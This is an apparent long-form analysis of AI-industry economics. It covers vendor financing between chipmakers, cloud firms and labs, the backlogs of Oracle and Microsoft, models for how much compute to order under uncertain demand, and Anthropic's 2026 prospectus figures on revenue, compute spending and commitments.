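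If demand falls, OpenAI can buy fewer chips and will earn fewer shares. AMD would lose the sales and whatever it spent preparing for them, but not a cash investment. The companies scheduled the first gigawatt for the second half of 2026, so even without delays OpenAI could have earned only a small part of the shares by the end of that year.

In September 2025, CoreWeave, which rents out AI servers, disclosed an agreement with Nvidia that had an initial value of $6.3 billion. The agreement requires Nvidia to buy, until April 2032, any covered data-centre capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to other customers.

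CoreWeave and its lenders pay for the chips, and ordinary customers pay rent to use them. Nvidia pays only when capacity goes unrented. Lenders can therefore count on some rent even if CoreWeave's customers leave, which makes it easier for CoreWeave to borrow for more Nvidia chips. Nvidia bears the loss on the capacity it covers, while CoreWeave's owners and lenders keep the risk on everything else.

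A guarantee costs Nvidia nothing while AI companies are competing for servers. In a slump, Nvidia would have to rent servers it might not need while selling fewer new chips. The agreement still had more than five years left in November 2026, and it is unclear whether Nvidia had bought any capacity under it by then.

### Following one dollar around the loop

Suppose Nvidia invests $1 in a lab. The lab spends it on renting servers, and the cloud company spends 60 cents of that rent on Nvidia chips and the rest on buildings, electricity and profit. (The 60 cents is invented for illustration.)

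| Step | Who pays | Revenue reported |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia buys shares in the lab | Nvidia, $1.00 | None |
| The lab rents servers | The lab, $1.00 | Cloud company, $1.00 |
| The cloud company buys chips | Cloud company, $0.60 | Nvidia, $0.60 |

The cloud company and Nvidia together report $1.60 of revenue, although nobody outside the loop has bought an AI product. Each company's accounts can be correct, because the lab did rent the servers and the cloud company did buy the chips. In practice, the cloud company usually buys the chips first and collects the rent over several years, so Nvidia records its sale long before anyone knows whether the lab can pay.

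If those chips cost Nvidia 15 cents to make, it has spent a net 55 cents for $1 of shares. But Nvidia gets this discount only if it could not have sold the chips to anyone else. During a shortage, another customer would have bought them, so the investment would change who receives the chips without raising Nvidia's revenue. Vendor financing is therefore most likely to inflate sales when supply has caught up with demand.

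The AMD deal has less effect on reported revenue. American accounting rules generally treat shares that a company gives a customer as a discount, so AMD has to subtract their value from its sales. An investor that buys shares at a fair price doesn't have to make this deduction.

OpenAI planned to spend most of the money it raised in early 2026 on Nvidia hardware, according to Longport. Microsoft took in about $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, nearly 11% of its revenue, according to appgefahren's *Microsoft*, which cites the company's regulatory filing. The $10 billion includes revenue from cloud services and Microsoft's share of OpenAI's sales.

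OpenAI's entire revenue that quarter was also about $10 billion. It had to pay Oracle, Amazon and its own staff as well, so much of the money it spent must have come from investors. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), citing The Information, put the year's cash burn at $45 billion, more than the roughly $35 billion in revenue OpenAI expected.

Microsoft also owns about 24% of OpenAI, a stake that reduced its net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release excludes gains and losses on the stake from "adjusted" profit but keeps sales to OpenAI in revenue, so the adjusted figures include the income from OpenAI but not the cost of owning part of it.

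### When vendor financing is sound

Vendor financing is common in other industries. Makers of aircraft and farm machinery have long lent to their customers, partly because they understand the equipment better than a bank does and can resell it if the customer fails. When a customer has plenty of buyers but not enough cash to serve them, supplier financing speeds up sales that real users will eventually pay for.

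There is good evidence that AI has real users. Hood said demand was increasing in many places, and Azure's revenue grew 48% in the year to September 2026. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly twice what it spent on computing and infrastructure. Nvidia's $30 billion investment in OpenAI was smaller than its data-centre sales in one quarter at the start of 2025, so the investment could explain only a small part of Nvidia's growth.

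A supplier that finances its customers risks losing its sales and its investments at the same time. Lucent and other telecoms equipment makers lent heavily to their customers in the late 1990s and took large losses when many of those customers went bankrupt. The customers' networks had carried some real traffic, but too little to repay the loans.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) makes the much stronger accusation that cloud companies had no reason to make labs economize, because the labs' higher spending on computing brought the cloud companies revenue and helped justify a higher valuation for the labs at the next funding round. Its main example is Amazon's stake in Anthropic. Amazon valued the stake at $60.6 billion by February 2026, based partly on its own assumptions.

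Grogan is right about the conflict of interest, but he overstates how much it explains. Other investors who received no cloud payments from Anthropic also bought its shares at rising prices. Labs had their own reason to train larger models, since better models had attracted more customers. Grogan said in March 2026 that the financing loop was collapsing, but Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of that year was about four times what Amazon had invested by March.

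OpenAI's position is more worrying than Anthropic's because customers covered less than half of the cash it expected to spend in 2026. Its suppliers' revenue is still real, but those sales can continue at the same level only if investors keep supplying money or customers pay much more.

### Oracle's backlog

Suppliers often answer doubts about demand by pointing to their backlog, the contracted revenue they have not yet earned. When a customer signs a five-year contract worth $100 billion, the supplier can add the full amount to its backlog immediately. It earns the revenue, and reduces the backlog, as it provides the service. A backlog is better evidence of demand than a sales forecast because the customer has signed a contract, but its value depends on whether the customer will be able to pay.

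Oracle's backlog reached $664 billion in September 2026, according to CNA's *Oracle tops estimates as AI demand tempers cash-burn fears*. The company expected about half of it to become sales within three years, an average of roughly $111 billion a year. By comparison, Oracle forecast total revenue of at least $90 billion for the current financial year.

OpenAI's contract with Oracle is worth $300 billion over five years from 2027. If all of it is in Oracle's backlog, OpenAI accounts for about 45% of the total. The backlog was $455 billion a year earlier, based on the increase reported in Asianet Newsable's *ORCL Stock Jumps After Strong Q1 Report*, and the contract would have been two-thirds of that. Oracle has since become less dependent on OpenAI, though some of its new customers may be other AI companies with similar forecasts.

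The Oracle contract costs $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's annualized revenue of $50 billion in November 2026. It would take 57% of the $105 billion in revenue that OpenAI expects in 2027. If revenue fell 20% short of that forecast, the contract would take 71%, before OpenAI paid Microsoft, Amazon or anyone else.

Oracle has to build before it can collect this money. In November it said it had secured all the funding for its current investment programme, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI*. The funding included money from share and bond sales and from Oracle's own suppliers. The first Stargate campus, in Abilene, Texas, was almost finished, and a second large Texas site had its permits.

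Some of Oracle's newer contracts carry less risk. Most of the orders it signed in the quarter to August 2026 require customers to pay in advance or bring their own hardware. Prepayments covered $11.4 billion of its $28.5 billion in capex that quarter. Payment in advance is much stronger evidence of demand than a contract to pay later, but the cash may still have come from the customer's investors. Oracle also said the newest contracts would not produce revenue before its 2028 financial year.

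### Microsoft's backlog

Microsoft's backlog of commercial contracts was $392 billion at the end of September 2025. When asked how much of it depended on a few customers, Hood said it covered numerous products and "customers of all sizes", according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. OpenAI had just agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, which the September figure did not include.

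Three months later the backlog was $625 billion. Microsoft disclosed that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of it, which Tunguz calculated to be $281 billion. The backlog had grown by $233 billion during the quarter, less than OpenAI's new commitment, so it would have shrunk slightly without that contract.

Microsoft's total backlog had risen 110% in a year, while the part from customers other than OpenAI had risen 28%, according to Neowin's *Microsoft's $81B quarter not enough to offset record AI spending*. The 28% includes a large commitment from Anthropic. Converge Digest reports that Microsoft attributed a 230% rise in new commercial bookings that quarter to OpenAI and Anthropic. By September 2026 the backlog had reached $677 billion, only 8% more than in December.

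Microsoft's managers cite a record backlog as proof of demand. Almost half of the December 2025 backlog reflected OpenAI's estimate of how much computing it would need and be able to afford. OpenAI could make that estimate partly because it expected investors to keep funding it, and investors could cite the computing capacity it had secured as a reason to do so. The contract obliges OpenAI to buy the computing, but its forecast could still be wrong.

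The same dependence exists across the whole market for AI computing. AIStockWire counted $1.57 trillion of signed compute contracts in November 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for 89% of that total. Microsoft, the next largest buyer, had signed for $71 billion.

Anthropic's noncancelable contracts give suppliers some protection. Suppliers can also rent unused servers to others, though probably at a lower price if a large lab has just failed. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no publicly disclosed cancellation terms, so outsiders cannot tell how much Oracle or Microsoft could collect if OpenAI's revenue fell far short of its plans.

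## How firms decide how much compute to order before the revenue exists

Every company that sells AI has to order computing capacity before it has the revenue to pay for it, though OpenAI's contracts are unusually large. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that the lead time for a data centre, the wait between ordering capacity and using it, is "a year or two".

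Other projects have taken about as long. Builders were at work on the Stargate campus in Abilene in January 2025 and had not quite finished 22 months later. OpenAI and AMD planned for roughly a year between signing their deal and installing the first chips. Power equipment can take much longer, up to six years for large gas turbines.

Companies also have to commit a lot of money at once. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, estimated that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50–60 billion to build and $15 billion a year to run, according to JawaPos' *Usai Bertahun-tahun Ikuti Aturan Apple, Zuckerberg Siapkan Rp 3.604 Triliun* (2026). His construction estimate is about twice S&P Global's. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, called committing so much at once the opposite of how a startup works, because a startup can test an idea in stages before putting in more money.

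### How growth and lead time enlarge an order

Suppose a lab wants its annual compute bill to be half its revenue. It needs capacity for the revenue it will have when the data centre opens, so it should order:

annual compute = ½ × current revenue × (yearly growth factor)^(lead time in years)

The table gives the order as a multiple of current annual revenue.

| Revenue growth | One-year lead time | Two-year lead time |
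|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times a year | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 3 times a year | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 times a year | 5 | 50 |

All six orders follow the same cautious policy. A lab may therefore order far more compute than its current revenue would justify because it is growing fast and has to wait a long time for delivery, even if it doesn't believe in AGI. The lab still has to forecast its revenue, and errors in the growth rate compound. If revenue grows fivefold a year instead of tenfold, after two years it will be a quarter of what the lab planned for.

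### Amodei's trillion-dollar order

Amodei illustrated this problem with Anthropic's revenue, which he said reached $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025, according to The Decoder. These figures were probably year-end run rates, not recognized revenue. Tenfold growth in each of the next two years would bring revenue to $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. On that forecast, Anthropic could order $1 trillion of compute a year starting at the end of 2027, or $5 trillion over five years.

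He said he could not place that order because even if revenue reached $800 billion, "there's no hedge on earth" that could save the company from bankruptcy. Revenue would be only $250 billion if it grew fivefold rather than tenfold, and $100 billion if the tenfold growth came a year late.

The $800 billion case is probably exaggerated. A fast-growing lab with that much revenue could raise at least some of the missing $200 billion, since investors were already covering a smaller shortfall at OpenAI. But no plausible lender would cover a $750 billion shortfall in one year, so the argument holds for the larger shortfalls.

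Anthropic's growth in 2026 shows how hard it is to forecast revenue. Tenfold annual growth from a run rate of $9 billion would have reached about $61 billion by the end of October, and Sacra estimated the actual run rate at $80 billion. But recognized revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, which would multiply it by 4.7 if sustained for a year. Amodei thought a trillion-dollar compute order would be fatal to the company at a similar rate, fivefold annual growth.

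Patel objected that someone who expected AI to match a "country of geniuses" within one to three years ought to buy far more compute. Amodei answered that the capability might arrive in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027, and that a company that had ordered for the earlier date would fail in the meantime. A lab's restraint is therefore weak evidence that its managers doubt transformative AI, since they may only be unsure of the date. Amodei also thought the industry was already building on the scale Patel had in mind. He estimated that it would add 10–15 gigawatts in 2026 and roughly triple that each year, reaching perhaps 300 gigawatts in 2029. At his price of $10–15 billion per gigawatt per year, 300 gigawatts would cost $3–4.5 trillion annually.

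Anthropic still committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, according to its prospectus (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). As of June, its customers had contracted to pay it only about $10.8 billion, and many of them can cut their usage or leave at short notice. Over the seven to ten years of its main cloud agreements, $475 billion averages $48–68 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year. If growth stopped, Anthropic could therefore just about cover the average bill, but it would have little or nothing left for salaries. Chip leases could also raise its total commitments to $750 billion.

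### Profit as a forecasting error

In Amodei's simplified model, a lab chooses its total compute in advance, and demand then determines how much of it serves customers. In his example, a lab pays $100 billion a year for compute, uses half of it to earn $150 billion from customers, and uses the other half to train new models. The lab makes $50 billion before its other costs. The table, in billions of dollars, extends his example to lower and higher demand.

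| Revenue | Compute serving customers | Compute left for research | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 30 | 70 | −10 |
| 150 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 240 | 80 | 20 | 140 |

A lab that underestimates demand makes a large profit but has little compute left for research. Unexpectedly high revenue therefore reduces the compute available for training in the short run. It can increase the training budget only later, after the lab uses its profits, or money from impressed investors, to order more capacity.

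Amodei said that a lab that put all its compute into training, and so had no revenue from serving customers, would be unable to raise money or sign compute deals for the following year.

### The order-size calculation

Suppose customers will want to spend either $60 billion or $180 billion on a company's AI next year, with equal odds. Each dollar of compute that customers use brings in two dollars of revenue, roughly the ratio Anthropic reports, and unused compute brings in nothing. The company has to order compute before it knows which amount customers will want to spend. The table shows its gain in billions of dollars.

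| Compute ordered | Demand is 60 | Demand is 180 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 60 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 90 | −30 | 90 | 30 |

All three orders have the same average gain. The company is certain to sell the first $30 billion of compute, and each dollar it spends beyond that breaks even on average, because it has a 50% chance of bringing in two dollars and otherwise brings in nothing.

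The company should therefore order another unit as long as:

chance of selling it × revenue if sold > cost

Dividing both sides by the revenue gives the general rule:

chance of selling it > cost ÷ revenue if sold

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. In the example, the larger order is better when the chance of high demand is above a threshold of 1 ÷ 2, or 50%. At 60%, ordering $90 billion gains $42 billion on average, clearly more than ordering $30 billion would. At 40%, the $90 billion order gains only $18 billion on average, less than the smaller order would.

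A company with high margins should build for demand that it thinks will probably not appear. If each dollar of compute earned $4, ordering another unit would be worthwhile with only slightly more than a 25% chance of selling it. Price cuts raise this threshold. Suppose each dollar of compute earned $2, which puts the threshold at 50%. If AI prices then fell by a quarter and usage stayed the same, each dollar would earn $1.50 and the threshold would rise to 67%. If prices halved instead, the company could at best break even.

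### Why a lab with little cash should order less

The rule so far gives a $30 billion loss the same weight as a missed gain of $30 billion. That is reasonable for a hyperscaler. Meta had $82.45 billion in cash and securities at the end of September 2026, and its operations brought in another $32.8 billion that quarter (Meta, 2026). But this cushion was shrinking, as capex had risen from $19.4 billion to $34.9 billion in a year and free cash flow had fallen from $10.6 billion to −$2.1 billion, according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

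Suppose a lab has the same forecast but only $20 billion in cash. If it orders $90 billion of compute and demand is low, it cannot cover the $30 billion loss and fails. Suppose failing would also cost it $50 billion in later profits. The large order then gains $90 billion or loses $80 billion, for an average gain of $5 billion, compared with $30 billion for the small order. The lab should place the large order only if the chance of high demand is above about 65%, while the hyperscaler's threshold is 50%.

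The difference is even greater when demand is late instead of absent. Suppose a company orders $90 billion of compute a year for five years. It loses $30 billion in the first year, when demand is low, and gains $360 billion over the next four, when demand is high. A hyperscaler could absorb the loss and end up $330 billion ahead, but the lab would run out of cash in the first year and never see the gains.

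Outside funding can remove the difference. If investors commit another $30 billion to the lab, it can survive a year of low demand and use the same 50% threshold as the hyperscaler, apart from what it has to give investors in return. They need to commit the money before anyone knows how high demand will be, because after a bad year they would charge more or refuse. The size of a lab's order therefore depends on its investors' expectations as well as its revenue so far.

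Having little cash can also encourage recklessness. Suppose a lab with $20 billion and no valuable future business to protect orders $90 billion of compute. Its owners either gain $90 billion or lose their $20 billion, in which case the supplier absorbs the other $10 billion of the loss. The owners' average gain is $35 billion, more than they would get from the cautious order. Suppliers such as Oracle therefore have good reason to demand payment in advance.

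### Is underinvesting the greater risk?

On Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), held in July, an analyst asked whether the hyperscalers might have too much capacity by the following year. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replied that for Google "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater". He said the infrastructure would last a long time and Google could use any excess across its other businesses.

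Zuckerberg made a more ambitious version of the argument in September 2025. He said that misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that it would be worse to plan for superintelligence in five years and see it arrive in three (Fortune, 2025). He accepted that AI investment might be a bubble and could end in a collapse.

Zuckerberg compared the size of two losses, but the decision also depends on how likely each one is. For example, building early might waste $200 billion if superintelligence arrives late, while building late might cost Meta $1 trillion if it arrives early. With those losses, building early is worthwhile if the chance of early arrival is above one in six. If building late would cost only $200 billion, the chance has to be above one in two. Zuckerberg gave neither a probability nor a cost for being late.

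Meta's managers seem to have been very unsure that their spending would work. NDTV's *Mark Zuckerberg Took $200 Billion AI Bet Before Knowing It Would Work* reports that in October 2026 Zuckerberg recalled asking Wang whether spending "$100 billion or $200 billion" would work, and Wang said it had been "not clear at all". Susan Li, the finance chief, had warned several times about the cost of failure. These recollections come from a podcast released on the day of a product launch, when a story about a brave bet was good publicity. They still suggest that Meta did not build only for sales it had already made.

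The order-size rule can include both parts of the underinvestment argument, the cost of a shortage and the value of spare capacity:

chance of selling it > (cost − recovery) ÷ (revenue + shortage cost − recovery)

Recovery is what the company gets for a unit it cannot sell as planned, and shortage cost is the future profit it loses when it has to turn a customer away. The table shows this for a dollar of compute that earns two dollars when customers use it.

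| Recovery | Shortage cost | Lowest chance of sale that justifies ordering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| $0.50 | 0 | 33% |
| 0 | $1 | 33% |
| $0.50 | $1 | 20% |

Pichai and Zuckerberg could therefore be right even if high demand is fairly unlikely, as long as spare capacity keeps much of its value and turning customers away is expensive.

Some evidence suggests that compute shortages are costly. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada used Meta's AI agent, Muse, in its first six weeks, but Meta had not launched it worldwide, partly because it needs so much computing power, according to The Business Times' *Meta boosts bet on AI with spending outlook, new stock class* (2026). Muse is free for most people, though, so it is unclear how much revenue Meta lost by waiting.

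Google avoided the glut that the analyst feared. Pichai (2026) reported in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that its cloud revenue grew 82% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. This growth supports his forecast of demand, but not necessarily his forecast of profit.

### What spare capacity is worth

Zuckerberg said in Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) that if superintelligence took longer than he hoped, Meta could use the extra compute to improve its advertising and recommendations, or sell it to other companies. At worst, he said, Meta would slow construction and accept "some loss and depreciation" until it could use everything it had built. Meta's shares fell sharply after the call, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025).

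In July 2026, Zuckerberg reported many offers for Meta's compute at prices well above what Meta had paid (*Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call*, 2026). The offers are good evidence that Meta had not overbuilt by then, but they are a poor guide to what its servers would fetch in a slump. Demand weak enough to leave Meta with spare capacity would probably do the same to its rivals.

Advertising is a better fallback because it depends less on the market for AI services. Zuckerberg said Meta kept finding profitable uses in its core business for more compute than it had. But internal demand can be misleading if teams do not pay the full cost of the servers they request. The most valuable uses also usually come first, so additional compute tends to be worth less.

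A lab can use unsold capacity for research, but it still has to pay for that capacity. Amodei also thought the returns on extra research compute diminished quickly. Raising research compute spending from $50 billion to $70 billion a year would pay for a model only about 1.4 times larger, so he might prefer to spend the extra money on engineers or on serving customers.

Companies can also limit the loss by ordering in stages. Li said that for 2028 and after, Meta was building data centres and networks first and deciding on servers later. If sites are half the cost of capacity, about the share Microsoft reported in 2024, a company in the earlier example could buy $30 billion of complete capacity, spend another $30 billion on sites, and add $30 billion of servers only if demand proved high. It would gain $90 billion if demand was high and break even if it was not, for an average gain of $45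 billion instead of $30 billion.

This works only if servers arrive soon after the company orders them. It also helps little in the near term because, according to Li, Meta planned to get as much capacity as possible for 2026 and 2027.

### When rivalry makes everyone overbuild

During the interview, Amodei asked whether spending $1 trillion a year on compute would bring much more benefit than spending $300 billion. Patel replied that it would if a competitor was spending $1 trillion. Amodei conceded there was some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

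Suppose four companies compete for customers who will spend $120 billion on AI in total, and serving them takes $60 billion of compute. Suppose also that this spending is split in proportion to each company's compute, because more compute means better models and faster service. If each company orders $15 billion of compute, each receives $30 billion in revenue and has $15 billion left after paying for the compute. If one company orders $28 billion while the others stay at $15 billion, it receives $46 billion and has $18 billion left.

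The other three companies have the same incentive, so all four keep expanding until each has ordered $22.5 billion of capacity. Each then gains only $7.5 billion, and together they have built $90 billion of capacity, 50% more than customers need. None of them can fix this alone, because a company that cut its order back to $15 billion while the others kept theirs would gain only $6.8 billion.

If *n* equal companies compete in this way, their total spending is (*n* − 1)/*n* of what customers spend. Two companies would build exactly enough in this example, and each additional company would add to the excess. A company that ordered less alone could be worse off, even though all four would be better off if they all ordered less.

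The four companies still make a profit, which fits Amodei's expectation that competition among three or four labs would not drive margins to zero. He compared the industry to a Cournot equilibrium, in which a few firms each choose their output independently and earn less than they could by coordinating. Growth also makes overbuilding less costly. If demand grew as fast as Microsoft's Azure did in the year to September 2026, it would absorb a 50% excess in about a year.

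Rivalry is a stronger reason to overbuild if companies that fall behind can never catch up. Meta's models disappointed developers in 2025, but in October 2026 its leaders claimed that a new model, Muse Wonder, matched OpenAI's and Anthropic's at coding and at financial and legal questions. If outside tests confirm this, falling behind set Meta back about a year but did not keep it out of the market. However, Meta planned to spend more than $200 billion on capital expenditure over the two years in which it caught up.

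## 2026: what the labs' revenue covers and what it does not

Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, was the first detailed public record of how much of a frontier lab's computing its customers pay for. The company amended it on 2 November to add third-quarter figures. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was nearly twice its compute bill and almost covered all its operating costs. But it had also signed contracts for later years worth many times its total revenue to date.

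### What Anthropic's revenue paid for

The table gives figures in billions of dollars, based on Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The outlet estimated the figures for free use and for research, and the last row is calculated by division.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| Compute and infrastructure, total | 2.33 | 8.95 |
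| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free use of Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $0.50 | $1.82 |

Revenue grew 14-fold while the compute bill grew less than fourfold. Revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

Serving paying customers cost $2.4 billion of the $16.3 billion in revenue, which left 85% for everything else. That margin is higher than Anthropic had expected to reach by 2028, although the two figures may not count costs the same way. Partner fees and marketing cost roughly $3.2 billion, research and internal computing at least $5.9 billion, and salaries, share awards and other expenses about $5.5 billion. This left an operating loss of $693 million.

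If Anthropic had done no research computing, it would have made an operating profit of about $5.2 billion. It probably could not have sustained that profit for long, because rivals often match a leading model within a year. Some research spending is therefore a cost of keeping existing customers, and the 85% margin excludes it.

The rest is a bet on later models. The blogger thezvi, who read the prospectus in detail, interprets Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to improve its own successors, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Anthropic added in the amended filing that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

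Anthropic's division of its compute also suggests that its managers expected more in the long run from research and internal work than from serving more customers. The company used at least two-thirds of its compute for research and internal work, even though each dollar it spent on serving customers brought in $6.84 and it says customers wanted more than it could supply. Moving some servers from research to customers might therefore have raised revenue quickly.

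This evidence is only suggestive. A subscriber who pays a fixed monthly fee brings in no extra revenue by using Claude more, so the next dollar spent on serving might have earned much less than $6.84. Anthropic also runs all its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it allocates that compute.

### Why revenue per compute dollar rose so fast

Anthropic links the rise to having bought capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. The capacity was fixed, so when demand surged, revenue rose much faster than costs.

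On that timetable, Anthropic placed orders between late 2024 and mid-2025 for much of the compute it used in the second quarter of 2026. The compute cost $5.6 billion, more than the company's revenue for all of 2025. Past revenue could not have paid for an order of that size, so Anthropic must have relied on investors' money, expected sales or both.

As in Amodei's simplified model, the second-quarter ratio was high partly because Anthropic had underestimated demand when it ordered compute. The $2.08 figure is therefore a poor guide to what the next dollar of compute will earn.

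### The third quarter

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion. Its total operating expenses were $17.5 billion, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic reports $17bn in Q3 revenue before supersized IPO* (The National, 2026). That total includes more than compute. If compute alone had cost $17.5 billion, revenue per dollar of compute would have fallen by more than half in three months.

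Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 was $9.9 billion. That is the nine-month total of $18.81 billion in CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) minus the first-half total, and The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) gives the same figure. The table shows five quarters in billions of dollars. Some entries are differences between published totals, and the entries for late 2025 are approximate.

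| Quarter | Revenue | Compute | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | 1.4 | 2.0 | $0.68 |
| Fourth, 2025 | 2.1 | 2.9 | about $0.70 |
| First, 2026 | 4.7 | 3.4 | $1.40 |
| Second, 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | $2.08 |
| Third, 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | $1.72 |

The ratio fell because Anthropic had run out of the capacity it had ordered in advance. It spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under its multi-year contracts. Its total compute bill rose by only $4.3 billion from the second quarter, so it was probably already renting some compute at short notice then.

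Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. The main causes were the short-term rentals and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Price competition is a more lasting concern. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is small next to growth of $5.4 billion, but Anthropic also expects to rent more expensive short-term compute soon, and both lower prices and higher compute costs would reduce the ratio further.

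### How a rising valuation produced an $80.7 billion loss

Most of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026 came from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares.

Suppose an investor lends Anthropic $1 billion and can swap the loan for shares worth $1 billion. If the shares then rise tenfold, the loan is worth $10 billion. Anthropic records the loan as a liability at its current value, so it books the $9 billion increase as a loss even though it has paid nothing. If the investor later swaps the loan for shares, the liability disappears and Anthropic never has to pay the $10 billion. Other shareholders do lose out, because they then own a smaller part of the company.

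Revaluing these notes and similar instruments accounted for $72.4 billion of the first-half loss. The same charge was $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025, according to Hindustan Times. The operating loss made up $0.7 billion of the remaining $8.4 billion of the first-half loss. Most of the rest probably came from recording the assets and liabilities created by financing agreements with partners. CNN Chile reports that this accounting was the main source of $10.4 billion in other expenses over nine months.

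The revaluation charge depends on how much investors expect Anthropic to earn. If they had expected less, the company's notes would have gained less value and it would have reported a smaller loss.

Cash shows more clearly how far costs had exceeded revenue. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to figures thezvi quotes. It had therefore used up only $9.4 billion since its founding, though interest on its savings probably lowers that figure a little.

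*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic had free cash flow of about $3.45 billion in the first half of 2026, after subtracting $482 million in capex from $3.93 billion in operating cash flow. Capex was low because Anthropic has mostly rented its machines. It now plans to buy some chips and install them in data centres that other companies run, so its capex will probably rise sharply.

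### Why the commitments range from $441 billion to $901 billion

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments differ by a factor of two, mainly because they count different contracts. Tully gives the lowest, having estimated that 70% of the $630 billion in seven large contracts was non-cancellable. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) compares several earlier and later estimates. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) gives the highest.

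| Total, in billions of dollars | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 441 | The part of seven contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel |
| 518 | Expected spending over a decade in an earlier, confidential prospectus, about 80% of it payable regardless of use |
| 630 | All of the same seven contracts, cancellable or not |
| 782–807 | All the deals named in the October prospectus, including minimums, maximums and estimates |
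| 895.4 | Purchase commitments and leases in the 2 November amendment |
| 900.9 | Purchase commitments and leases in a later version of the prospectus |

The last total leaves out another $150–175 billion of agreements without fixed dollar amounts. Including them would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

The seven contracts differ in how easily Anthropic could leave. The terms below are those that Tom's Hardware compiled from the October prospectus.

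| Supplier | Billions of dollars | Runs until | How Anthropic could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about 161.2 | Five-year leases, starting at different times | Only after a default |
| Google | at least 114.5 | 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | at least 110.0 | 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | at least 44.9 | 2033 | If Microsoft breaches the contract, or for capacity it fails to deliver |
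| Nscale | up to 44.6 | 2033 | If Nscale misses delivery or reliability targets or breaches the contract |
| Lambda | about 41.3 | 2034 | If Lambda misses delivery milestones or breaches the contract; either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda fails to lease a site in time |
| SpaceXAI | up to 120.5 | 2029 | On 90 days' notice once initial periods end in early 2027 |

The contracts with Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft add up to $431 billion, close to Tully's non-cancellable total. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon the minimum payments even if it leaves the servers idle.

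The SpaceXAI contract commits Anthropic to much less than its full value, because Anthropic can end it by giving notice. The contract costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. If Anthropic gave notice at the end of March 2027, it would pay about $22 billion for roughly seven months at that rate, plus whatever it had paid earlier. But SpaceXAI can also give notice, so Anthropic cannot rely on keeping the capacity until 2029.

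All these totals grew quickly. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, which exclude equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later. Its quarterly revenue grew by a slightly larger factor over the same period.

### How much revenue the commitments require

The $895.4 billion in the November amendment is spread over the years to 2045, but Anthropic expects to spend half of it by the end of 2030. About $69.8 billion is due in the year to September 2027 and another $378 billion over the following three and a quarter years, an average of $116 billion a year. The remaining $448 billion averages $30 billion a year from 2031 to 2045, although the spending is unlikely to be even.

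The commitments for the next year are about as large as Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace, $68 billion. Anthropic's run rate had reached $81 billion by the end of October, up $10 billion in a month, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

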